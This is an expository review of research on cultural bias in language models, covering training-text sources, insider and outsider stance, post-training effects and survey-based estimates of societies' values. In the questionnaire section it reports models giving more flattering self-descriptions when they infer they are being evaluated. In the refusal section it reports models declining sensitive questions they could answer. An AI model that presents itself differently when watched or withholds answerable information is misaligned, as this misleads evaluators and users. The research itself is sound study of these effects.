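Plenty of writing does describe hidden motives. In *Les Liaisons dangereuses* (1782), a French novel in letters, two aristocrats explain to each other in detail how they seduce and deceive people. *The Tale of Genji*, written in Japan in the early eleventh century, follows courtship and rivalry at the imperial court. The records of London's Old Bailey, free to read online, cover nearly 200,000 criminal trials between 1674 and 1913 and often include testimony from servants, neighbours and shopkeepers.

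Private writing sometimes becomes public too. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, an official investigation released its employees' emails. The version researchers use has about half a million messages from some 150 people, mostly senior managers, who were writing to colleagues and not to the public. Anonymous forums contain far more writing of this kind, because people post things there that they would hide from their families.

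These sources distort social life in other ways. Novelists need conflict, so schemers are probably more common in fiction than in offices. A quarrel reaches court only if nobody settled it earlier, so court records leave out the work of the most skilful peacemakers. Gossips exaggerate their rivals' scheming. Even anonymous posters who ask strangers to judge a family row usually tell only their own side.

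But these errors don't all point the same way. People flatter themselves and run down their rivals, and a reader who has seen enough of both learns how much of each to believe. When a minister resigns "to spend more time with the family", experienced readers suspect the minister was forced out. A language model is trained to predict both the press release and the gossip column that follows it, so it can also learn that the stated reason may not be the real one. Flattering accounts should do the least damage where candid accounts of similar events are also plentiful.

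English has a great many novels and memoirs. Russian, French, Japanese and Chinese also have long traditions of both, and much of this writing is now digital, so this kind of text is not confined to WEIRD societies. China's courts have put well over 100 million judgments online, but rules from 2016 exclude divorce judgments, which would be among the most informative about family life.

In many other places, people talk candidly, but not in a form that developers can collect. They tell stories about cunning relatives aloud, or gossip in private groups on WhatsApp, WeChat or Telegram. Zhou and colleagues point out that people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to write where AI companies can easily collect the text. If a language's web pages come largely from governments and religious organizations, a model's training text in that language may contain the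 respectable version of events and little that contradicts it. Most of the candid text in the language may be translations of foreign fiction and court cases.

### Writing as an insider or an outsider

If outsiders wrote much of the text about a society, a model may take an outsider's point of view when it writes about that society. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) tested this by having five models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people. The 4,000 prompts covered ten countries equally and varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. To classify each reporter as sounding like an insider or an outsider, the researchers used another language model, chosen because it agreed best with two human experts.

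In scripts set in the United States, the reporter tended to ask thoughtful questions that assumed shared experience. In scripts set in China or Pakistan, the reporter more often asked about traditions and how they were surviving in the modern world. The table shows how often the reporter sounded like an outsider.

| Country | Average of five models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
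| United States | 11% | 5% | 21% |
| India | 36% | 19% | 51% |
| China | 47% | 42% | 52% |
| Pakistan | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Russia | 53% | 42% | 62% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59% | 49% | 67% |
| Mexico | 61% | 57% | 64% |
| Cuba | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| Zambia | 61% | 53% | 68% |
| Papua New Guinea | 83% | 73% | 94% |

Two of the models, Qwen and DeepSeek, come from Chinese companies, yet they wrote about China as outsiders in 45% and 52% of scripts, compared with 9% and 21% for the United States. The vocabulary follows the same pattern. Words that stood out included "inclusion" and "individualism" in scripts about the United States, "piety" and "lantern" in those about China, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" in those about Papua New Guinea.

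Wan and colleagues suggest that models are overfamiliar with American culture and unfamiliar with others. The results for India fit that explanation, since Indians write a great deal in English. The results for Mexico fit it less well, because there is far more text by Mexicans than by Zambians, but the models sounded like outsiders equally often in both countries. It may also matter who usually conducts such interviews. English-language interviews with people in Mexico or Papua New Guinea are often the work of foreign correspondents, so a model that writes one in that style is imitating the genre accurately.

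When Wan and colleagues had a model check its own script against fairness principles and revise it, the gap between the United States and the other countries shrank by an average of 61%. So part of the outsider's stance is a default that instructions can change. But the judge rated only how the reporter came across. The revised reporter may sound like a local because they no longer ask what a lantern festival is, without knowing any more about how people behave at one.

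In a larger audit, *Not What, But How* (June 2026), Pawar, Masud and colleagues collected 376,350 questions that people had asked in 57 Reddit communities about India, South Korea, Turkey, China, Russia, the Philippines and the United States. They chose Reddit partly because members of such communities draw on experiences and norms that outsiders may lack. They had three open-weight models answer every question as a "helpful assistant", and told the models which community each question came from but didn't instruct them to play a local. Language models then labelled each answer for several features, including whether it took an insider's stance.

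Of the three models, Ministral, from the French company Mistral, sounded like an insider most often, and Meta's Llama did so least often. The ranking held across the countries and subjects that the researchers examined, so whether a model sounds like an insider depends on the model as well as on the society. All three developers probably train on much of the same web text, so the difference may come more from how they taught their models to talk to users.

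Ministral sounded most like an insider, but it also generalized about groups the most. This runs against Pawar and colleagues' suggestion that a model without an insider's perspective might fall back on sweeping statements about a group. A model can apparently sound local without making careful claims about local people. The audit did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that sounds like a confident insider in Manila could still be wrong about the Philippines.

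The labels are reasonably sound but not perfect. When two people checked a sample, one accepted all the "insider" labels and the other accepted only 75%. Llama 3.1 8B judged insider stance and was also one of the models being judged, though it was not told which model had written each answer.

### Looking good on questionnaires

Models also show what psychologists call socially desirable responding, which means answering to look good rather than to describe oneself accurately. According to Amidei and colleagues, Salecha and colleagues showed in 2024 that once models from several families could infer that someone was evaluating them, their answers to personality questionnaires shifted towards traits that people admire.

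Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far answers can move in this direction. They wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people with known personalities and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer a questionnaire as each person. Every model answered twice for each person, first told to be as honest as possible and then told to "give a really good impression". Psychologists use the same comparison to study faking in people.

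The questionnaire also came in two formats. In the usual one, the model rated each of 60 statements for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared the same statements in pairs and chose which described the person better, and by how much. The statements in each pair were about equally flattering or unflattering, so the model could not make a good impression just by agreeing with the flattering ones. For example, "Respect others" appeared with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties".

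For each model and each of five personality traits, Okada and colleagues calculated an effect size:

effect size = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

The shift is the change in a person's estimated trait score between the honest and the flattering answers, and is positive when it goes in the admired direction. Shifts up to 0.2 counted as negligible, and shifts above 0.5 as large enough to make a questionnaire unsafe to use. With ordinary ratings, most models' average shift was above 0.5, and all 45 combinations of model and trait showed a statistically significant shift towards looking good. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 did, and most models' average shift was below 0.5. However, the answers to matched pairs recovered the imaginary people's personalities somewhat less accurately.

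The shifts were about as large as those in studies of people told to fake their answers, but the comparison is rough. Effect size depends on both the size and the consistency of the shifts. An average shift of 0.6 gives an effect size of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.5 if it is 1.2. A model that improves all 50 imaginary people by a similar amount can therefore produce a large effect size from a modest change. Okada and colleagues also warn that the human studies used different questionnaires and scoring.

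More importantly, the models were following instructions. The experiment shows that they can identify answers that look good and give them on request, but it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted. Salecha and colleagues' result is better evidence that models do this without being asked.

What looks good also varies between societies, so a model that presents itself well by American standards may seem boastful elsewhere. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9. "Make friends easily" scored 8.07 and "Keep in the background" 4.70. In a separate check on English adjectives, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ones, but nobody tested them against the norms of a society that prizes reserve. Okada and colleagues say researchers should redo the ratings for each new language or culture.

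Post-training is at least as likely a cause of this habit as the flattering self-descriptions on the web. Okada and colleagues call the lean towards idealized answers unsurprising, because developers train most models to be helpful and avoid giving offence. Web text is also full of people who boast about revenge, insult strangers and admit to doing no work. A model that only continued such text would sometimes answer a questionnaire as those people would, but an assistant rarely does. Both causes could be involved, because a model could learn from web text which answers people admire, then learn in post-training to give them. All nine models in the study had been through post-training, so the results can't show how much each cause contributes.

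## What training after the text stage changes

Most of the models in the survey studies were finished assistants, so their Western lean could come from the pretraining text, from post-training or from both. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but developers control it much more closely. Some developers release both the base model, which has not been post-trained and only continues text, and the post-trained version, so researchers can compare the two.

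### How post-training could add a skew

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. The writer of the examples, often another language model, determines what a good answer sounds like. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) traced the training of four assistants, checked the language of two sets of examples, and found that one was 87% English and the other 99.9%.

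Developers then usually have people or another model compare answers, and train the assistant to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. OpenAI reported that its raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most developers of human-written preference data since then have not said who their raters were, according to Ryan and colleagues. GPT-4 was the rater for three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues studied.

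A developer can also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them, as Anthropic has done with Claude. A principle that may look neutral, such as respecting the user's choices, could favour a daughter who wants to move away over parents who want her to stay.

In one common form of preference training, the software rewards highly rated replies but penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

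new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where r is the rating of the reply, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the invented dinner example, the pretrained model accepted a first offer of food 74% of the time when the prompt gave no hint of place, and 14% when the host lived in Tehran. Suppose raters like a warm acceptance enough to triple its weight against a refusal. The default rises to

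0.74 × 3 / (0.74 × 3 + 0.26) = 0.90

and the rate in Tehran rises to 0.33. If the raters' taste multiplies the weight by ten, the guest in Tehran accepts 62% of the time. A model that had learned the Iranian custom badly also reached about 62%, so the two models would look the same from outside, although only one of them lacked the knowledge.

However, training does not always pass raters' preferences on to the model. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model for an assistant called Starling. A reward model is a program that learns to predict ratings and then supplies them during training. The researchers took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Only Morocco ranked above the United States, and the reward model's ranking of about 20 countries closely matched their popularity among Americans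 in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93).

But the assistant trained on these ratings still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts seldom asked for opinions about countries, so the ratings had little chance to change the rankings. A rater's preference for some countries over others may therefore do little harm, while a preference for a certain way of apologizing could affect thousands of training examples.

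### Opinions before and after

Ryan and colleagues tested whether post-training changed the opinions that models express, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers agreed more with Nigerians' than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. Afterwards they agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. Llama 2's answers already agreed more with Americans' than with those of people in Jordan or China, and post-training widened the gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The other assistants shifted in the same direction. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans, so the shift was towards Western opinion in general.

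These shifts are small, and part of them may come from models learning how to answer a questionnaire at all. A base model that hasn't learned to choose an option may spread its probabilities almost evenly across the options, and its answers will then look most like those of whichever population is most divided.

A word-guessing game that Ryan and colleagues used to test English dialects shows how hard it is to tell whether post-training creates a skew or reveals an existing one. The models read transcripts of American, Indian or Nigerian players giving each other hints and had to name the secret word. The base models got only about 5% or 8% right in every dialect. After fine-tuning, one model gained 36 points on American English, 28 on Nigerian English and 20 on Indian English. The gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17. But when a model gets nearly every word wrong,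 its scores can't differ much between dialects, so the base models may already have understood Americans better. In that case, post-training only revealed a skew that came from the text.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites Rozado's finding that most conversational models leaned left on political tests, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. Fine-tuning may have created the lean, or the base models may have looked neutral because they were answering partly at random.

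### A narrower range of answers

A model's answers can become less varied without becoming more American. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through the three stages of post-training that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. At each stage, the model was given short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions.

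| Stage | Correct answers | Spread relative to people | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal. Distance is roughly how many steps on the answer scale the predictions would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of people's answers. The base model's answers varied somewhat more than people's. Learning from example answers then halved the spread and hardly improved accuracy. All four versions scored lower than the 52.6% they would have got by always giving the most common answer to each question. A gap also opened between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries in how much of the variety in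 people's answers the model kept.

Further training on survey answers raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the spread of predicted answers fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.11 for Nigeria. When Ziaei had the model sample answers from its probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, only 3.7% of the predictions changed. The probabilities lacked variety, so changing how the model picks answers could not restore it.

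The base model received its questions as text to complete, while the later versions received them as chat messages, so the change in format may have contributed to the first drop. The exact figures may not hold for other questions or models, since the test used six questions and one family of models.

### Local norms and personal preferences

If post-training taught every model Western individualism, assistants should favor personal preferences over local custom more often than their base models do. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 318,720 short scenarios covering well over a hundred countries. In one, guests in India are expected to wait for the host before eating, but someone would rather start while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

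Post-training changed the five families with base versions in different directions. Llama allowed preferences much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo followed the norm more, with the largest change in Mistral. Borah and colleagues compared these shifts with the developers' descriptions of their training. Meta describes training Llama on human feedback to be helpful and safe, which could teach it to treat a stated preference as a goal to support. Mistral describes its assistant mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. These descriptions are too vague to show what caused the shifts, and five families are not enough to establish a pattern.

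Even a model's general leaning depended on how the question was asked. In one experiment, OLMo followed the norm about 97% of the time. Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. When OLMo answered the same questions, it chose the preference much more often than people did. Mistral, the strictest model in the main test, was among the closest to people's overall rate.

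People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. So a model that treats "wait for the host" as binding at every Indian dinner may be following a foreigner's idea of the rule. The post-trained models also allowed preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in Middle Eastern or Asian ones. This might reflect real differences in how strict the norms are, or stereotypes about those differences.

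### Why assistants keep mentioning Japan

Post-training can also change which societies a model uses as examples. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What values shape family life?", and put them to eight models in 24 languages, telling the models to choose a place themselves. The models mostly named countries where the language of the question is official. Of the other countries, they named Japan most often and the United States second most often. Five of the eight models named Japan more often than the United States, two named the United States more often, and Gemini named them equally often.

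The researchers then compared eight other models before and after post-training, in English only. The table gives averages per model.

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Evenness of mentions (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. Their figures support this well for Japan, whose mentions rose in all eight models, but not for the United States. The base models left far more questions unanswered, which lowers all their counts. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell slightly, from 28 to 26. Total mentions of the United States fell in four of the eight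 models. Mentions became less evenly spread across countries in every model except a small version of Gemma.

For the OLMo models, the researchers could also test the stage between the base model and the finished assistant. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-2-32B, mentions of Japan rose from 61 to 361 at that stage, then fell to 221 by the end of training. Unlike the base models, the assistants were not given sample questions and answers first, but OLMo assistants that were given the same samples still favoured the United States and Japan.

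The training text matters here too. Across the 24 languages, the eight assistants named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84).

A model can mention Japan often without behaving as Japanese people do. When asked for an interesting custom, it may choose one from Japan because writers so often use Japan as an example of a distinctive culture, but its answers to a values survey could still resemble those of Finns.

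### The developer's own country

After post-training, all three versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned the United States less and China much more. In the smallest version, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310. This result and the contrast Kan and colleagues found between Chinese and Western models both suggest that developers can shift a model toward their own country.

Czolgowski and Iyasele found no such home advantage when they compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents from the three countries. No model fitted its own country best, and the Chinese model's fit with Chinese respondents was the worst of all nine combinations. The Chinese model was by far the smallest, though, so its poor results may have little to do with its origin. A model's origin is also hard to define when its developer starts from another company's model, as AceGPT's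 did.

A small amount of extra training can change which groups a model represents well. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model on fewer than 1,200 examples to improve its answers for the five groups it had represented worst. Its answers improved for all five, and the average error fell by 17%. But elderly Chinese people then replaced American groups as the ones the model represented worst. A developer who corrects a model for one population needs to check the others again.

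### When a model declines to answer

Post-training also teaches a model when not to answer, and a refusal is easy to mistake for ignorance. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive because the questions concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. The post-trained models declined to answer 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions, such as how important family is.

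The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the country's average:

accuracy = 1 − |answer − country average| / length of the scale

Zahraei and colleagues scored each answer by dividing its error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1, so an answer three points off on a scale from 1 to 10 scores 0.67. When a model declined to answer, they calculated the average answer implied by the probabilities it gave the numbered options at the start of its reply. On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, and the answers that models gave openly scored 0.690. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of 23 post-trained models. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that post-training often blocks knowledge of local opinion without erasing it.

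The difference is only a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and some of it could come from how Zahraei and colleagues measured it. They compared an average over the options with a single chosen answer. If the country's average is 3 and a model gives equal probability to 1 and 5, its hidden average is exactly right, but either answer is two points off. They counter this kind of objection by pointing out that ordinary questions showed no such gap.

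The two scores also come from different mixtures of questions. Models most often declined questions about homosexuality, though they were fairly accurate when they answered. They readily answered questions about gender equality and were often wrong. When the researchers expanded the sensitive group to 222 questions, the gap in average accuracy disappeared. They take this to mean the effect is limited to the few subjects that safety training targets.

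OLMo-32B declined 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after the final stage. The accuracy of its remaining answers was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667, so there is no sign that it lost knowledge of local opinion as refusals rose. This evidence is limited, because the model may have declined questions it would have got wrong, which would raise the accuracy of the rest. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on sensitive questions and was hardly more likely to decline them than harmless ones, so post-training doesn't always lead to heavy refusal.

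Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by an average of 0.050, more than the gap between hidden and open answers. Nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic. In Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Zahraei and colleagues can't tell whether the models had less information about these societies in their own languages or were worse at processing the languages.

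### Inferring what a model learned from how an assistant behaves

An American answer or a refusal is weak evidence that a model's pretraining text lacked the relevant social norms, because post-training can produce either response in a model that has learned them. Competent behaviour is better evidence of knowledge. A model that can convincingly turn down rice in Tehran must have learned how at some stage, though possibly from post-training examples rather than ordinary text.

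This matters most for sexual morality, where evidence of a WEIRD lean is among the strongest but safety training is also common. When an assistant rates homosexuality 10 out of 10, its developer may have trained it to. The same assistant's know-how about declining an invitation is more likely to come from the text, since developers have less reason to train for it.

Base models are also an imperfect guide to what models absorb from human text, because they follow instructions poorly and newer ones have trained partly on text written by AI assistants. A habit from one company's post-training can therefore appear in another company's base model and look as if it was learned from people. Searching the training corpus for the source of an answer, as Li and colleagues did with OLMo, can partly correct for this, but only when the corpus is open.

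Current evidence suggests that post-training adds to the skew more by narrowing a model's answers than by making them more American. Small models from 2023 shifted towards American opinion by a few points, and norm-following did not change in a consistent direction. The loss of variety was larger, and in both Tulu and OLMo most of it occurred during training on example answers. To measure the raters' influence separately, researchers would have to give copies of one base model to raters from different societies, keeping everything else the same.

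An assistant's behaviour may be most misleading about the tacit social strategies it has learned when those strategies are disreputable. Developers train assistants to be honest and considerate, so an assistant may avoid suggesting how to sideline a rival or feign reluctance to get a better price. Novels, court records and office emails contain many examples of both tactics, so this avoidance is poor evidence of how much the assistant learned about them.

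## How well models estimate the values of other societies

A language model with Western defaults may still estimate other societies' values accurately. To test this, researchers ask a model how people in a particular country think, or tell it to answer as one of them, and compare its answers with survey responses from that country.

Estimates can go wrong in three ways that need different remedies. Suppose a survey asks people to rate the statement "A guest should refuse the first offer of food" from 1 (disagree) to 10 (agree), and a model's default answer is 3. The numbers in the table are invented.

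| | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 7 | 2 |
| Model that projects its own norm | 5 | 2 |
| Model that exaggerates a stereotype | 9 | 2 |
| Model that flattens | 7 | 0.5 |

A model that projects its own norm onto another society gives estimates too close to its default, while one that exaggerates a stereotype overstates a real difference. A model can also get the average right but understate how much people vary. For example, it might estimate that nearly all hosts in a country expect guests to refuse an offer at first, when many may be happy with a guest who accepts at once. Telling a model to give local custom more weight would reduce projection but make exaggeration worse.

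### Moral values in 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues tested language models' estimates of moral values in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, March 2026). The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers adjusted the results to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

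As Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They repeated each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, then ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMa models and Google's Gemini Pro. To measure the overall error for a country, they combined the errors on the six values:

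distance = √(sum of (estimate − people's average)² over the six values)

An estimate that is half a point off on each of the six values has a distance of √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.2. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries.

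Two further tests gave similar results. In the first, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, then prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The second test used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. Using data from 63 countries, the researchers again found large errors for non-Western populations.

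Dolan compares the pattern to a human bias called valence inaccuracy, in which people overestimate the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimate those of other groups. But the models could make these errors without rating Canadians as more moral than Nigerians. If the real averages are 3.2 in Canada and 4.0 in Nigeria, a model that estimates 3.6 for both overestimates Canada by 0.4 and underestimates Nigeria by 0.4. A model that makes countries too similar can therefore produce much of the reported pattern, although this wouldn't explain why the errors differ from value to value.

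Some of the error may come from differences in how readily populations choose the ends of a rating scale. A model could judge Moroccans' values correctly and still mispredict their questionnaire answers. The main sample also came from the internet so, as with other online samples, the models' estimates may be even further from the values of the general population. The GPT versions are old, but newer models make a similar mistake about everyday behaviour.

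### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) studied everyday norms, which are closer to social know-how. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario put one of 15 behaviours in one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

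All four models underestimated how much the societies differed. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so a general failure to use the whole scale doesn't explain the result.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the correlation across societies between the estimates and the survey results. The average correlation was only .23 to .33, whereas sampling error in the survey would have limited even perfect estimates to about .90. The table gives GPT-5's results for some of the behaviours, averaged over the ten situations.

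| Behaviour | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | .62 |
| Flirting | .58 |
| Cursing or swearing | .42 |
| Laughing out loud | .28 |
| Shouting in anger | .23 |
| Arguing | .16 |
| Bargaining | .12 |
| Using a mobile phone | .12 |
| Talking | .07 |

The models did best on behaviour that people often call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. Reporting bias would have this effect, because a travel guide will probably warn visitors about kissing in public, but few writers discuss where people may chat. The explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours. Even so, the models' weakness on arguing and bargaining, which people use to influence one another, is a bad sign for their grasp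 of tacit social strategy.

The researchers also collected default answers by leaving out the society's name. In three of the four models, these were closest to the model's own estimate for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The default answers were less close to what Americans had actually said. When they were compared with each society's actual answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

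Prompts in local languages helped a little, but the estimates for different societies remained too similar. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference when prompted in either English or Arabic.

The survey did not use nationally representative samples, and about 70% of its respondents were students. But when the researchers told GPT-5 to estimate for students, its results hardly improved. In an earlier study by the same group, language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most people did. Models seem much better at estimating what is acceptable in one well-documented society than how societies differ.

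### Flattening

To estimate a country's range of opinion, and not just its average, researchers often have a model play many individuals in turn. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that such simulations flatten and misportray identity groups. For *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave two Claude and two Llama models the characteristics of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with those people's. In the American data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In World Values Survey data from 63 countries, country also explained more of the variation in most models' answers than in people's, for nearly every question.

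Flattening can cause this exaggeration, although Chen and colleagues call the two opposites. Their measure, like cultural distance, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. If the two samples are the same size, country explains 4% of the variation. Now suppose a model gives everyone the majority answer of their country. Every simulated person in the first country says yes and everyone in the second says no, so country explains 100% of the variation. The model has both majorities right, but it exaggerates the difference between the countries because it leaves out the minorities.

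Differences in method help to explain why *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerated differences between countries, while Eriksson and colleagues found that models understated them. Eriksson and colleagues asked for averages. Chae and colleagues generated 300 respondents per country with four open-weight models and compared the full distributions of their answers. When the prompt gave only the country, the distributions differed between countries 1.8 to 5 times as much as real ones. When it gave a detailed personality and life history instead, they differed only 14% to 59% as much as real ones. Those details came from the same list for every country, which probably removed real differences along with stereotypes.

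Asking models directly for the range of people's answers may be a better way to learn about variety. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, the models' distributions came much closer to people's in both surveys. So the models had some information about disagreement that they did not use when answering as one person. They were still poor at predicting individuals: on the World Values Survey, their single answers were right 17% to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for a simple table of the most common answer among people with similar characteristics.

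Flattening affects Western populations too. Ziaei found that a survey-trained model kept very little of the variety in Nigerian answers, but *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models' ratings of emotions with people's, found that models lost the most variety when they answered as Americans. Disagreement within a country does not seem to explain why models simulate some countries badly, since *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found no consistent link between the two.

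### Building a population from real answers

Naming a country usually moves a model's answers in the right direction, but often not far enough. According to *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), an evaluation of 107 countries found that naming the country reduced cultural bias for about 71% to 81% of them. The May 2026 paper *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* placed Gemma-4-31B on the Inglehart–Welzel map. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, the model moved away from its Western default but consistently stopped short of that country's real position, so it still projected some of that default onto the country. Its answers also varied too little. Many of the 2,000 sampled for each type of prompt fell on exactly the same points of the map, whereas real respondents were widely scattered.

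The paper's remedy is to give the model one real person's values at a time. The researchers take a World Values Survey respondent from the target country, and a language model turns each of their answers to the ten map questions into a sentence beginning with "You". The sentences should not suggest more than the answers do. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not imply that the person is conservative about everything. Sentences written without this precaution gave worse results.

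A model then reads the whole description, or persona, and gives a probability for each answer to a new question. Averaging these probabilities over many personas produces the estimate for the country. The researchers tested 12 models on 35 other survey questions in ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map. Personas gave smaller errors than country prompts in most cases. Errors fell most for countries such as Ghana, and this narrowed the gap in accuracy with the United Kingdom, where country prompts already worked fairly well.

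The answers still varied less than people's, so the researchers added a calibration step. The usual way to increase variety is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. On a rating scale, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. The calibrated probability of an answer is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(β × answer)

where T is the temperature, "answer" is its number on the scale, and β takes whatever value restores the original average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 4 probabilities of 2%, 94%, 3% and 1%, an average of 2.03. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 10%, 70%, 13% and 7%, but raises the average to 2.17. With the correction, the probabilities are about 14%, 72%, 9% and 4%, and the average is 2.03 again.

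The researchers chose the temperature for each question using the other questions, so the calibration didn't use the answers the model had to match. After calibration, the model's distributions of answers were much closer to people's. This shows that a model can often infer some of a person's views from their other views. It doesn't show that the model had much information about Ghana, because the personas supplied real Ghanaians' values. Some of the inferences are also easy. For example, a persona includes how important God is to someone, and one of the test questions asks how important religion is. The method also needs a survey of the society, and no such survey exists for most unwritten social rules.

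### Reading ethnographies

The best available evidence about the values of many small societies is an anthropologist's description. Such descriptions might correct a model's assumptions if the model could read them accurately. Some researchers have already built bargaining agents from ethnographic profiles, and those agents depend on the same ability.

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Six models read the texts and recorded features such as whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how emotionally intense it was. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, received only details such as the ritual's name and culture and had to search the web. The researchers scored the results with the F1 measure:

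F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's reported features that are actually present, and recall is the share of the features present that the model reports. If a text contains 10 features and a model reports 20, of which 8 are correct, the model's precision is 0.4, its recall 0.8 and its F1 0.53.

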